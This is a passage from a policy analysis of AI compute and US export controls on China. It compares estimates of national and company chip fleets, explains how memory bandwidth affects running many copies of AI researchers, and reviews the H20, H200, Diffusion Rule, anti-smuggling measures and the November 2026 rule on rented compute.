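Ord makes an exception for someone who needs excellent performance on only a few tasks, such as finding information about chemical or biological weapons, and so could spend heavily on each one. This approach probably helps less with AI research, which includes a huge amount of routine work, although a thief might use it for a few important design decisions.

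Heavy reasoning could also get a developer past the threshold without a larger training run. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations uses 10,000 times as much inference compute to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. A developer that could run 145,000 copies at the normal rate could run only about 14 this way. The approach may also fail, because current methods often reach a plateau where more compute doesn't help. Ord expects companies to find ways to raise these plateaus, but says this takes substantial research and engineering, and the most capable models are still likely to be those trained with a lot of compute.

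### How reinforcement learning blurs the distinction

Reinforcement learning combines training and running a model, which are separate activities in the argument so far. The model has to generate many attempts at each task before the developer can score them and adjust the weights. Generating the attempts is inference, even though it is part of a training run.

Generating the attempts a model learns from can be much of the computation in training. Learning from a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, so if the developer trains the model on every attempt, generation takes a quarter of the operations. If chips do useful arithmetic only a quarter as fast when generating text as in training, generation takes 57% of chip time. If the developer also discards three out of every four attempts because they teach the model little, that share rises to 84%.

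A developer could generate these attempts on many small groups of chips instead of one large cluster, and could include chips that suit inference better than training. This is possible because each copy can work on its own task, as an AI researcher would, and needs only new weights from time to time. The size of the developer's "training run" would then depend partly on its total compute, which makes it harder to say whether the size of the run or total compute matters more.

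Synthetic data makes it even harder to separate training from inference. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on data from many runs of o1. If such methods account for a growing share of the improvement in models, a rule aimed at large clusters will miss more and more of training.

Reinforcement learning hasn't made the initial training on text unnecessary. xAI used about 10²⁶ operations on reinforcement learning for Grok 4, and Ord thinks this did not significantly improve performance. He calls this inconclusive, since it is only one model, and developers have had time to improve their methods since. The initial training still needs many chips with fast links between them, so a shortage of large clusters could hold a developer back even if it had plenty of compute for generating attempts.

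### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

In November 2026, the United States began requiring licences to rent Chinese companies large amounts of computing power in overseas data centres. The first reports of the rule's effects suggest that large training runs are still hard to do without.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters article in The Business Times from November 26, reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month. The model has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the one behind Z.ai's existing products. According to a person familiar with the matter, Z.ai had still hoped to finish training and release it by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

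GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule took effect on November 19, so the rule can't explain that delay. The same person attributed it partly to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. This is some evidence that Z.ai relied on distillation and that losing it made a large model harder to finish.

Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 that week, built on its existing 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, a developer can make considerable progress without a larger initial training run.

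Moonshot depends more on rented chips. It has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the company expects releases to be 12 months or more apart if it loses all its overseas compute, and that chips available in China couldn't make up the shortfall. In that case, Kimi K4 might not appear until about mid-2027.

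This is a forecast from one anonymous source, and it assumes a complete loss of access that hasn't happened. VOA reports that data centres that already served Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027 to obtain permission. Moonshot is also looking for compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

Even if the forecast is right, it doesn't show that the final training run is what limits Moonshot. If compute limits every stage of developing a model, a company that loses half its chips will take twice as long, whether it used them for one large run or hundreds of small experiments. The report doesn't say how Moonshot divides its rented chips between the two.

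Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects limits on rented compute to have a major impact on the large initial training runs behind flagship models. He expects safeguards against distillation to have a quicker effect, because they interfere with the later training that companies use to improve models between flagship releases. The impact on companies that only use AI appears to be small. The founder of one Chinese education company said in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that very few developers of AI applications train their own models, and that those that do don't need very advanced chips.

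The gap between Chinese and American models may already be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites an estimate that it could reach nine months. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' index, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which lowered Chinese models' relative scores. The new rule was too recent to have had much effect on either model.

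Whether China can do without rented Nvidia chips depends largely on Huawei. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with it on systems that use its Ascend processors. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether such systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. Chips that fail too often for a months-long run might still be good enough to run copies of a finished model, since a fault in one copy needn't stop the others.

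## Whose compute counts

Z.ai's Huawei systems and Moonshot's rented Nvidia chips both count towards China's total compute, but neither company can use the other's chips. The claim about aggregate compute therefore depends on whose total we mean. A country's stock is every AI chip that its companies and government own or can rent. A developer's fleet is all the chips that one developer uses. Its research compute is the part of the fleet that it uses for training, experiments and automated AI researchers rather than for serving customers.

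A larger fleet or a larger national stock speeds up research only if somebody can turn the extra chips over to it.

### Who uses the world's AI chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, or 10% to 15% of the world's operational compute.

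Epoch AI published newer estimates in September 2026 for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Its central figures for the five fleets add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the operational total if installation takes three months and 51% if it takes six. Epoch AI thinks the true share was probably below half. The remaining chips ran open-weight models, served cloud customers and powered the recommendation systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see, among other jobs.

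The table combines these estimates with figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). All are in H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Owned by it or its parent | Fleet | Research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | very little | 1.74 million | about 0.9 million |
| Google DeepMind | 5.0 million | 1.58 million | around 1 million |
| Anthropic | very little | 1.19 million | probably over 0.6 million |
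| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.3 million | 1.0 million | no estimate |

Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used. But almost a third of Google's chips were probably not yet running, and DeepMind had about 46% of the running chips. DeepMind therefore had slightly less compute than OpenAI on the central estimates, although the 90% intervals overlap so much that either could have had more. DeepMind may still have had more research compute, because it pays less for its chips and Google's spending on AI research was close to OpenAI's.

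Anthropic's fleet was about two-thirds the size of OpenAI's, but most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training. If that share was three-quarters, the two companies had the same amount of research compute. Neither fleet sizes nor national totals would show this.

These estimates are rough, especially for Google and Meta, which don't publish how they divide their chips. It is also unclear which chips to count as part of a company's fleet. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that may amount to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total, partly because OpenAI may have no power to reassign them to research. It includes similar chips in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for them, so perhaps a tenth of Anthropic's fleet may be unavailable to its researchers.

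### The American and Chinese totals

Published comparisons of American and Chinese compute range from about 2 to 1 to 49 to 1, mainly because they count different things.

| What the comparison counts | United States to China |
|---|---|
| Electrical capacity of data centres | 2.3 to 1 |
| Number of AI chips | 3.1 to 1 |
| Performance of large clusters in one dataset | 5 to 1 |
| Heim's shares of AI compute | 6.4 to 1 |
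| Compute acquired since 2022 | about 7 to 1 |
| Compute for training | about 16 to 1 |
| Compute produced in 2026, with no sales or smuggling to China | 21 to 1 or 49 to 1 |

The lowest ratio comes from SemiAnalysis figures in Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), which put data-centre capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and 24 in China. Electrical capacity is a poor measure of compute because older or weaker chips do less arithmetic with the same power. China has plenty of electricity and can build data centres quickly, but it lacks the advanced chips to fill them.

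*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. These totals count every chip equally, regardless of power, and exclude chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad. About 1.9 million of the Chinese chips were models like Nvidia's H20, which does arithmetic at only 15% of the speed of an H100.

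China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their computing power, according to Epoch AI import data reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. If we adjust CSIS's count for this difference, the American advantage rises from threefold to about sixfold.

That is close to the shares in Heim's RAND commentary, 77% for the United States and 12% for China, although he describes the American advantage as "roughly 10 times". It is also close to Epoch AI's figure of 72% for the US share of compute acquired since 2022. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the United States about 75% and China 15%, but these are shares of only the large clusters in its dataset.

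The highest ratios of American to Chinese compute measure annual production. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that if China received no American chips, legally or by smuggling, the United States would have 21 or 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China, depending on the numerical precision used to rate Nvidia's newest chips. China would still have the chips it acquired in earlier years, so its disadvantage in total compute would be much smaller.

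It is harder to tell what the sixteenfold figure measures. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* attributes it to the same institute and describes it as an advantage in training compute, alongside an estimate that China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents in total. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives the same ratio for "AI computing power" in general. But sixteen times 4.6 million is about 74 million H100-equivalents, which is probably more than all the AI chips in the world provide.

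The present world total can be roughly estimated from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts long-run growth at about 3.3-fold a year. Growth slowed to 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian press report on Epoch AI's data. At these rates, the total in mid-November 2026 was between about 46 and 57 million. If American companies hold three-quarters of that, they have roughly 35 to 43 million. China's total is probably between 4.6 and 6 million, so American companies have roughly six to nine times as much.

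This estimate still uses H100-equivalents, which don't account for the memory that AI researchers need. ChinaTalk's April 2026 article, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, counts China's 1.5 million H20s as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, even though an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running models.

The American lead in capacity to run agents, which depends on memory as well as arithmetic, is probably larger than the lead in arithmetic alone. Epoch AI has an index that estimates how many agent requests a chip can handle at once when each has about 262,000 tokens of stored context. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can only rent or smuggle, supply 73% of the world's capacity on that index but 50% of its arithmetic capacity. The index is theoretical, and nobody has published it for each country. In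 a test with Kimi K3, the newest Blackwell system managed only about half the predicted output.

### What makes up China's supply

If ByteDance rents a chip in Malaysia from an American company, the chip is American by ownership, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use. Epoch AI counts chips as Chinese if they were sold to companies based in China, and leaves out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk counts all the chips that Chinese companies can use, including rented ones.

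ChinaTalk put the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Its central estimates were:

- about 1.03 million rented abroad
- about 900,000 made by Chinese companies, more than three-quarters of them by Huawei
- about 460,000 bought legally from foreign companies
- about 450,000 smuggled

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute China's models would need, also came to 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk says this method relies heavily on guesses.

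Without rented chips, the April total is about 1.8 million. This agrees well with Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates that China had 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of its compute. The amount of smuggling is very uncertain, however, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

By November 2026, ChinaTalk had a new model, which estimated that China rents about a fifth of its compute, down from more than a third in April. It also estimated that rented chips provide a third of the compute China can use to train frontier models, and that this third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. If nearly all rented chips can be used for frontier training, these estimates imply that China's total compute is equivalent to about 6 million H100s. The estimated amount rented is slightly higher than in April, so its share fell because the estimate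 of China's other compute grew.

The change also shows how uncertain estimates of rented compute are. ChinaTalk calculates that sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. If so, the April figure of 1.03 million was probably too high, unless Chinese companies gave up a lot of rented compute elsewhere. King (2026) had suggested in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that compute rented from American cloud companies could be increasing China's total by more than 60%, and so make up over a third of the enlarged total.

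The Institute for Progress gives a smaller total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1 million, or nearly a quarter, is rented. Hindustan Times reports that the institute counts another fifth as smuggled. The remaining 55% or so, about 2.6 million, must be Chinese chips and legal imports. The two organisations therefore agree fairly closely on how much compute China rents, and differ mainly over how much it has in China.

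### Moving chips into research

A company can give its researchers more chips by diverting those that serve customers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could have nearly doubled its research compute this way, but doing so would have cut off about a billion users and the revenue they bring in. OpenAI might do this for a few weeks if it expected a decisive research advance, but probably not for a year.

Google and Meta have other businesses that compete for their chips. About half of Google's AI compute serves cloud customers, including Anthropic, so taking those chips back could mean breaking contracts. Around half of Meta's supports its recommendation systems, which help sustain an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year. If Meta had given its AI laboratory every chip it was running at the end of 2025, the laboratory's fleet would have been about as large as OpenAI's. The technical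 obstacles to reassigning these chips seem smaller than the commercial ones, because Meta's recommendation systems use models of the same general design as language models.

Developers can also pool compute by renting it from one another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. The contract moved this compute from one frontier developer to another without any government involvement.

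A government could go further and order companies to contribute chips. CSIS expects China to do this, and argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough compute for one laboratory to match the American leaders. In 2023, China created a Central Science and Technology Commission, under Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, with authority over technology policy. Its National Unified Computing Power Network, launched in 2022, is meant to pool computing power the way a grid pools electricity.

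The network's goal for 2025 was 300 exaflops, or 3 × 10²⁰ operations a second. By CSIS's conversion, that equals about 75,000 H100s, less than a twentieth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of that year. Newer facilities are larger. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, describes a cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips in Zhengzhou that belongs to a national supercomputing network. Li claims the cluster could meet 5% to 10% of China's demand for tokens if it did nothing else.

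Some of China's best models also come from companies with relatively few chips. The Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and priority access to the best Chinese ones, while Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have far fewer. But most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so ByteDance could run Moonshot's model on its own chips. To create a single research programme, the government would mainly have to make the companies share their results and agree on what to work on.

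A Chinese programme would have less control over rented chips than over its own. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November 2026, after American officials raised concerns. A programme that depended on foreign data centres could lose up to a quarter of the country's compute in the same way.

### Why scattered chips can still run researchers

CSIS's argument for concentration is mainly about training, which needs many chips in one place. Suppose a developer wants to train a trillion-parameter model at two sites joined by a 100-gigabit-per-second link. In the simplest method, each site calculates an adjustment to every parameter, and the sites combine their results before the next step. At two bytes per parameter, each site has to send 2 terabytes per step, which takes 160 seconds. Over 250,000 steps, the transfers alone take more than 460 days, while the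 whole run might take 90 days on one large cluster.

Copies of an AI researcher only need to exchange text. If 145,000 copies each write 10 tokens a second, together they produce about 6 megabytes a second. The same link could carry about 2,000 times as much. Each site also needs a full set of weights, which takes 160 seconds to receive and doesn't have to be sent again until the model changes.

Developers can reduce data traffic between sites during training by having the sites combine their results less often. CSIS cites reports that China already trains some models across several data centres, but thinks this approach requires breakthroughs in methods that let sites work without waiting for one another. An experiment that fits on eight or even a thousand chips can run at any site that has them, while a near-frontier experiment needs a large cluster.

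The distance between a data centre and its users matters much less than the distance between its chips. ChinaTalk suggested in April that long-distance communication delays would probably keep Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs. A reader objected that the delays were unlikely to be a barrier. The newer ChinaTalk estimate supports that objection, since it treats rented chips as especially useful for training because they come in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips do.

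That estimate counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as suitable for frontier training. If rented chips make up a fifth of China's total compute and a third of the compute in these clusters, then about two-fifths of China's compute is outside them. Those chips could run automated AI researchers, so a comparison of training compute understates how many of these researchers China could run.

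Differences between chips also cause more trouble in training than in inference. China's supply includes H20s, several generations of Huawei processors and chips from at least ten smaller companies. When different chips work on one calculation, the faster ones often have to wait for the slower ones. Separate copies of a model can each run at their own speed, although engineers still have to adapt the software to every type of chip. According to ChinaTalk, how well Chinese chips perform in practice is an open question.

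### How a country with a sixth of the compute could match a leading company

Suppose one country has 12 million chips and another has 2 million of the same kind. The first country's leading developer uses 1.8 million, or 15% of the national total. Half of those serve its customers, which leaves 900,000 for research. The second country's government puts 45% of the country's chips into a single research programme, so that programme also has 900,000.

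If each country used a tenth of its research compute to run AI researchers, each would have 90,000 chips for them. Suppose both use the same model, and the cluster that trained it had 100,000 chips and could run 145,000 copies. Each country could then run about 130,000 AI researchers. The smaller country could spread its copies over dozens of sites, as long as they used the same weights and shared their results.

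The larger country's other developers might have several times as many AI researchers between them. But unless the developers share their results, the country's best model may improve little faster than if its leading developer worked alone. If the larger country pooled 45% of its chips as well, it would have six times as many AI researchers as the smaller one. With a duplication exponent of 0.5, it would progress about 2.4 times as fast, before counting its advantage in experiments.

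The smaller country has to devote 45% of its chips to the programme to reach this position, while the leading developer's research uses only 7.5% of the larger country's chips. At the end of 2025, China would have needed about a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's April estimate to match OpenAI's research compute. Without rented chips, it would have needed half. It would also have needed a model as good as OpenAI's to get the same work from each copy.

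## Which chip controls limit the running of many copies

Chips scattered over dozens of sites can run about as many copies of an AI researcher as the same chips in one place. A control that only stops a rival from building a large cluster therefore does little to reduce the number of copies the rival can run. To do that, a government has to reduce the rival's total stock of chips or make each chip worse at running models.

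The table lists the main US controls by what they restrict.

| Control | What it restricts | What it mainly limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chip thresholds, October 2022 | Chips with both fast arithmetic and fast links | Large clusters |
| Chip thresholds, October 2023 | Arithmetic performance, in total and per unit of chip area | Both, except for chips with slow arithmetic and fast memory |
| High-bandwidth memory, December 2024 | A component of AI chips | The total, through China's own chip production |
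| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Arithmetic performance shipped to a country or company | The total outside China |
| H20 licence requirement, April 2025 | Memory bandwidth and links | The total, especially for running models |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | Arithmetic, memory bandwidth and sales volume | The total, loosely |
| Foundry rules, 2025 and 2026 | Manufacturing of advanced chips for Chinese designers | The total |
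| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Computing power that overseas data centres rent to Chinese companies | Both |
| Measures against smuggling | Illegal shipments | The total |

### Thresholds for individual chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first thresholds on October 7, 2022, and replaced them a year later with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Under the 2022 version, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both its arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. The link limit was 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100 but needed no licence, because its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of the H100's 900.

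The 2023 rule dropped the link speed test and relied on total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence.

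BIS also set limits on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without these limits, a designer could have split one powerful chip into several weaker ones and joined them in a single package. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, notes that the rule also required exporters to notify the government before selling certain chips just below the main threshold. This lower tier began at a TPP of 2,400 for most designs, and at 1,600 for those with a performance density of at least 3.2.

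None of these limits applied to memory. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a density of about 2.9 and a TPP of 2,368, just over 1% below the 2,400 limit.

### What an H20 can do

The H20 does arithmetic at 15% of the speed of an H100, but it has more memory and reads it 19% faster. The H200, a later version of the H100 with better memory, became important in 2026. The first four rows of the table come from Nvidia's data sheets. The last two rows are theoretical maximums for a single chip running a 32-billion-parameter model in 8-bit arithmetic, with each parameter stored in one byte. Each copy's stored context takes up 4 gigabytes in the long-context case, or roughly 30,000 tokens in a common design, and 0.1 gigabytes in the short-context case.

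| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | 148 | 989 | 989 |
| Memory, in gigabytes | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth, in terabytes a second | 4.0 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| Link speed, in gigabytes a second | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Tokens a second with long contexts | 670 | 500 | 930 |
| Tokens a second with short contexts | 4,600 | 20,100 | 30,900 |

With long contexts, an H20 can hold 16 copies in memory and an H100 can hold 12. Both take about 24 milliseconds to read their full memory and generate one token per copy, so the H20 produces a third more text. With short contexts, each chip can hold hundreds of copies, and the H20's slow processors limit its output. The H100 produces more than four times as much text as the H20 in that case.

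An AI researcher working through a codebase or a long chain of reasoning is much closer to the first case. But it also has to read a lot, and reading speed depends on how fast the chip does arithmetic. On these figures, an H100 takes about 3 seconds to read 100,000 tokens into the example model, while an H20 takes about 22 seconds. A developer with both chips could use H100s for reading and H20s for writing.

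Training also depends mainly on arithmetic, so a developer would need about 670,000 H20s to match a training cluster of 100,000 H100s. The H20's links are as fast as the H100's, but connecting and powering that many chips would be extremely difficult.

The H20's share of China's compute therefore depends on the measure. H20s made up 8% of ChinaTalk's April total when measured by arithmetic, but China's 1.5 million H20s have as much memory bandwidth as about 1.8 million H100s. If the rest of China's chips had the same ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic as an H100, the H20s would have supplied about 40% of the country's memory bandwidth. This figure is rough, since Huawei's chips have somewhat more bandwidth for their arithmetic than an H100 does. Even so, a threshold based only on arithmetic missed a large part of China's capacity to run models.

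### The dispute over selling the H20

Somala argued for banning the H20 mainly because it is useful for running models in China's scattered clusters, and the comparison with the H100 supports that argument. Reinforcement learning strengthens it, because H20s can also generate the attempts a model learns from during training.

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. This was the first US restriction on sales of finished AI chips to focus on memory bandwidth. In July, the government reversed course and said it would grant licences.

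Supporters of sales made two main arguments. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, which could use the revenue to develop better chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that selling China Nvidia's fourth-best chip would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

Sacks's argument about Huawei depends on whether the company could make more chips if it had more customers. US controls on memory and chipmaking equipment already limit its production. While those limits hold, an H20 sold to China mostly adds to the country's stock of chips instead of replacing a Huawei chip. The argument is stronger over several years, because Huawei might benefit more in that time from the extra revenue and from more developers writing software for its processors.

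Lutnick's argument holds only if China accepts dependence on American chips. If it does, the United States can stop sales later, but it can't take back chips already installed, and Chinese companies could keep using those to run copies of newer models as developers release them. The Chinese government has discouraged purchases, which suggests that it sees the risk of that dependence.

### The H200 and the cap on sales

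In January 2026, BIS made it easier to get licences for considerably better chips. Chips are eligible for case-by-case review if they have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The H200 is well within both limits. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both, with a TPP of about 36,000 and bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes a second.

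BIS had now included memory bandwidth in a published threshold for finished chips, but set it high enough to admit the H200, which has 20% more bandwidth than the H20 and does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast. Replacing H20 sales with the same number of H200s would therefore help China more with training than with running agents that use long contexts. In the 32-billion-parameter example, an H200 generates only about 40% more text than an H20 when contexts are long.

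The rule also limits a supplier's sales of an eligible chip to China to half of what it sells to American customers, measured in TPP. If Nvidia sold a million H200s in the United States, it could sell 500,000 to China. By ChinaTalk's estimate, those 500,000 would have slightly more arithmetic performance than everything China had legally bought from foreign companies by April. They would have about as much memory bandwidth as 720,000 H100s.

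This cap limits total compute because it applies wherever the chips end up and however the buyer arranges them. But it rises when American companies buy more of the same chip and falls when they move to newer ones, and isn't tied to any estimate of how much compute would be dangerous.

The remaining conditions are mostly about who uses the chips. According to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2026), the buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the exporter must list remote users from China and several other countries. An independent laboratory must also test every shipment. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the easier policy covers only exports from the United States. A chip made in Taiwan would have to enter the United States first to qualify, because BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for shipments between other countries.

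China can also limit its own chip imports, and a US sales cap has no effect if China imports less than the cap allows. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told import agents not to bring in H200s, although it reported later that month that the government had approved a first batch. Chinese companies still wanted the chips. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without a decision. Approval would have roughly doubled China's supply of rented and overseas compute.

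### Limits on memory as a component

China can also add to its total by making its own chips, which need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted HBM sales to China. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that BIS also extended its rules to more products made outside the United States. This mattered because two of the three leading HBM makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean.

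Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limit the number of chips China can make, whether a developer uses them for training or for running copies. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks of HBM, so one million stacks are enough for 125,000 chips. If Huawei used half as much memory in each chip, it could make more of them, but each would hold fewer copies and read their stored context more slowly. The loss would be smaller in training, which depends less on memory bandwidth.

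The 2024 rule covered separate memory stacks but not memory packaged with a processor, so it did not restrict the H20. Each H20 contains 96 gigabytes, three-quarters as much as a Huawei 910C. China's 1.5 million H20s contain as much memory as about 1.1 million 910Cs. Controls on separate stacks and on finished chips work much better together, since a ban on stacks achieves less if the same memory can enter the country inside a finished chip.

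China may eventually make enough high-bandwidth memory itself. In September 2025, Huawei announced that its next Ascend chips would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design. The announcement didn't establish how much of this memory Huawei could manufacture, which matters more for China's total inference compute.

### Quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, was the most direct attempt to limit total compute. It kept the existing restrictions on China and divided most other countries into two groups. The United States' closest allies could buy freely. Each country in the much larger second group had a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, although companies with special authorisation could bring in more.

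A quota of this kind counts chips in small clusters as well as large ones. In the earlier illustration, where 100,000 chips run 145,000 copies, a country that used its whole quota could run about 72,000 copies. But a quota measured in TPP doesn't account for memory, so a country could run more copies by buying H200s than by buying the same number of H100s.

The rule also limited where companies could put their chips. Under the broadest authorisation, a company from an allied country could keep no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside a list of trusted countries, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. Under one exception described by JD Supra, exporters had to give BIS a certification before the first shipment if the total exceeded 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

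These quotas would have restricted the places where Chinese companies rent chips, though they didn't apply to China itself. In the first ten months of 2026, the sites in Johor and Batam that probably serve Chinese tenants added compute equal to fourteen times the basic quota for one country. Nearly all the compute that Epoch AI tracks at such sites is in Johor. Special authorisations might have allowed some of this growth, but its size suggests that the quotas would have constrained it.

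After industry and allied governments protested, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this also removed the rule's control on exporting model weights. The US government had tightened limits on Chinese companies' access to chips but dropped a restriction on the models they could run on those chips.

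### Smuggling

A smuggler can split a large order into many small shipments. The buyer may find it hard to build one big cluster from the chips, but can still use every chip to run copies. Enforcement against smuggling therefore limits the total number of copies much more than a threshold for cluster size does.

Many of the recent measures are meant to establish who will actually use a chip. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with headquarters in China, even if the delivery address is elsewhere. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* reports that BIS confirmed this requirement after companies asked whether it still applied after the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule adds a licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and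 Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight, shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless all the parties have prior approval.

The known cases are large. ChinaTalk reports that the US government has confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. It also cites a New York Times investigation into Aivres, the American arm of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Even very new chips have reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, which mentions that Nvidia B300s were found in a data centre used by China Telecom.

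### The November 2026 rule on rented compute

Chinese companies could avoid both smuggling and import restrictions by renting chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how this became common. In 2023, BIS banned exports of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether that included chips a Chinese company only rented. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

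BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS decides each application individually.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, summed across all the covered chips these companies can access. Dividing by the H100's TPP gives about 760 H100s. The chips can be in one data centre or in several "linked" ones, which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system.

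The rule reaches well beyond new shipments to Chinese tenants:

- If a data centre starts renting chips to Chinese companies after it has installed them, that change of use can itself require a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips.
- A company from a third country can't avoid the rule by training or supplying models for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).
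- An overseas data centre gets no exemption because an American company operates it.
- If a data centre refuses to provide enough information about its customers, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the problem.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad stresses in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) that they must have the licence by February 17, 2027, and that applying by then isn't enough. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect had 30 days to arrive. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so BIS may still revise the details.

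### Why the threshold reaches running as well as training

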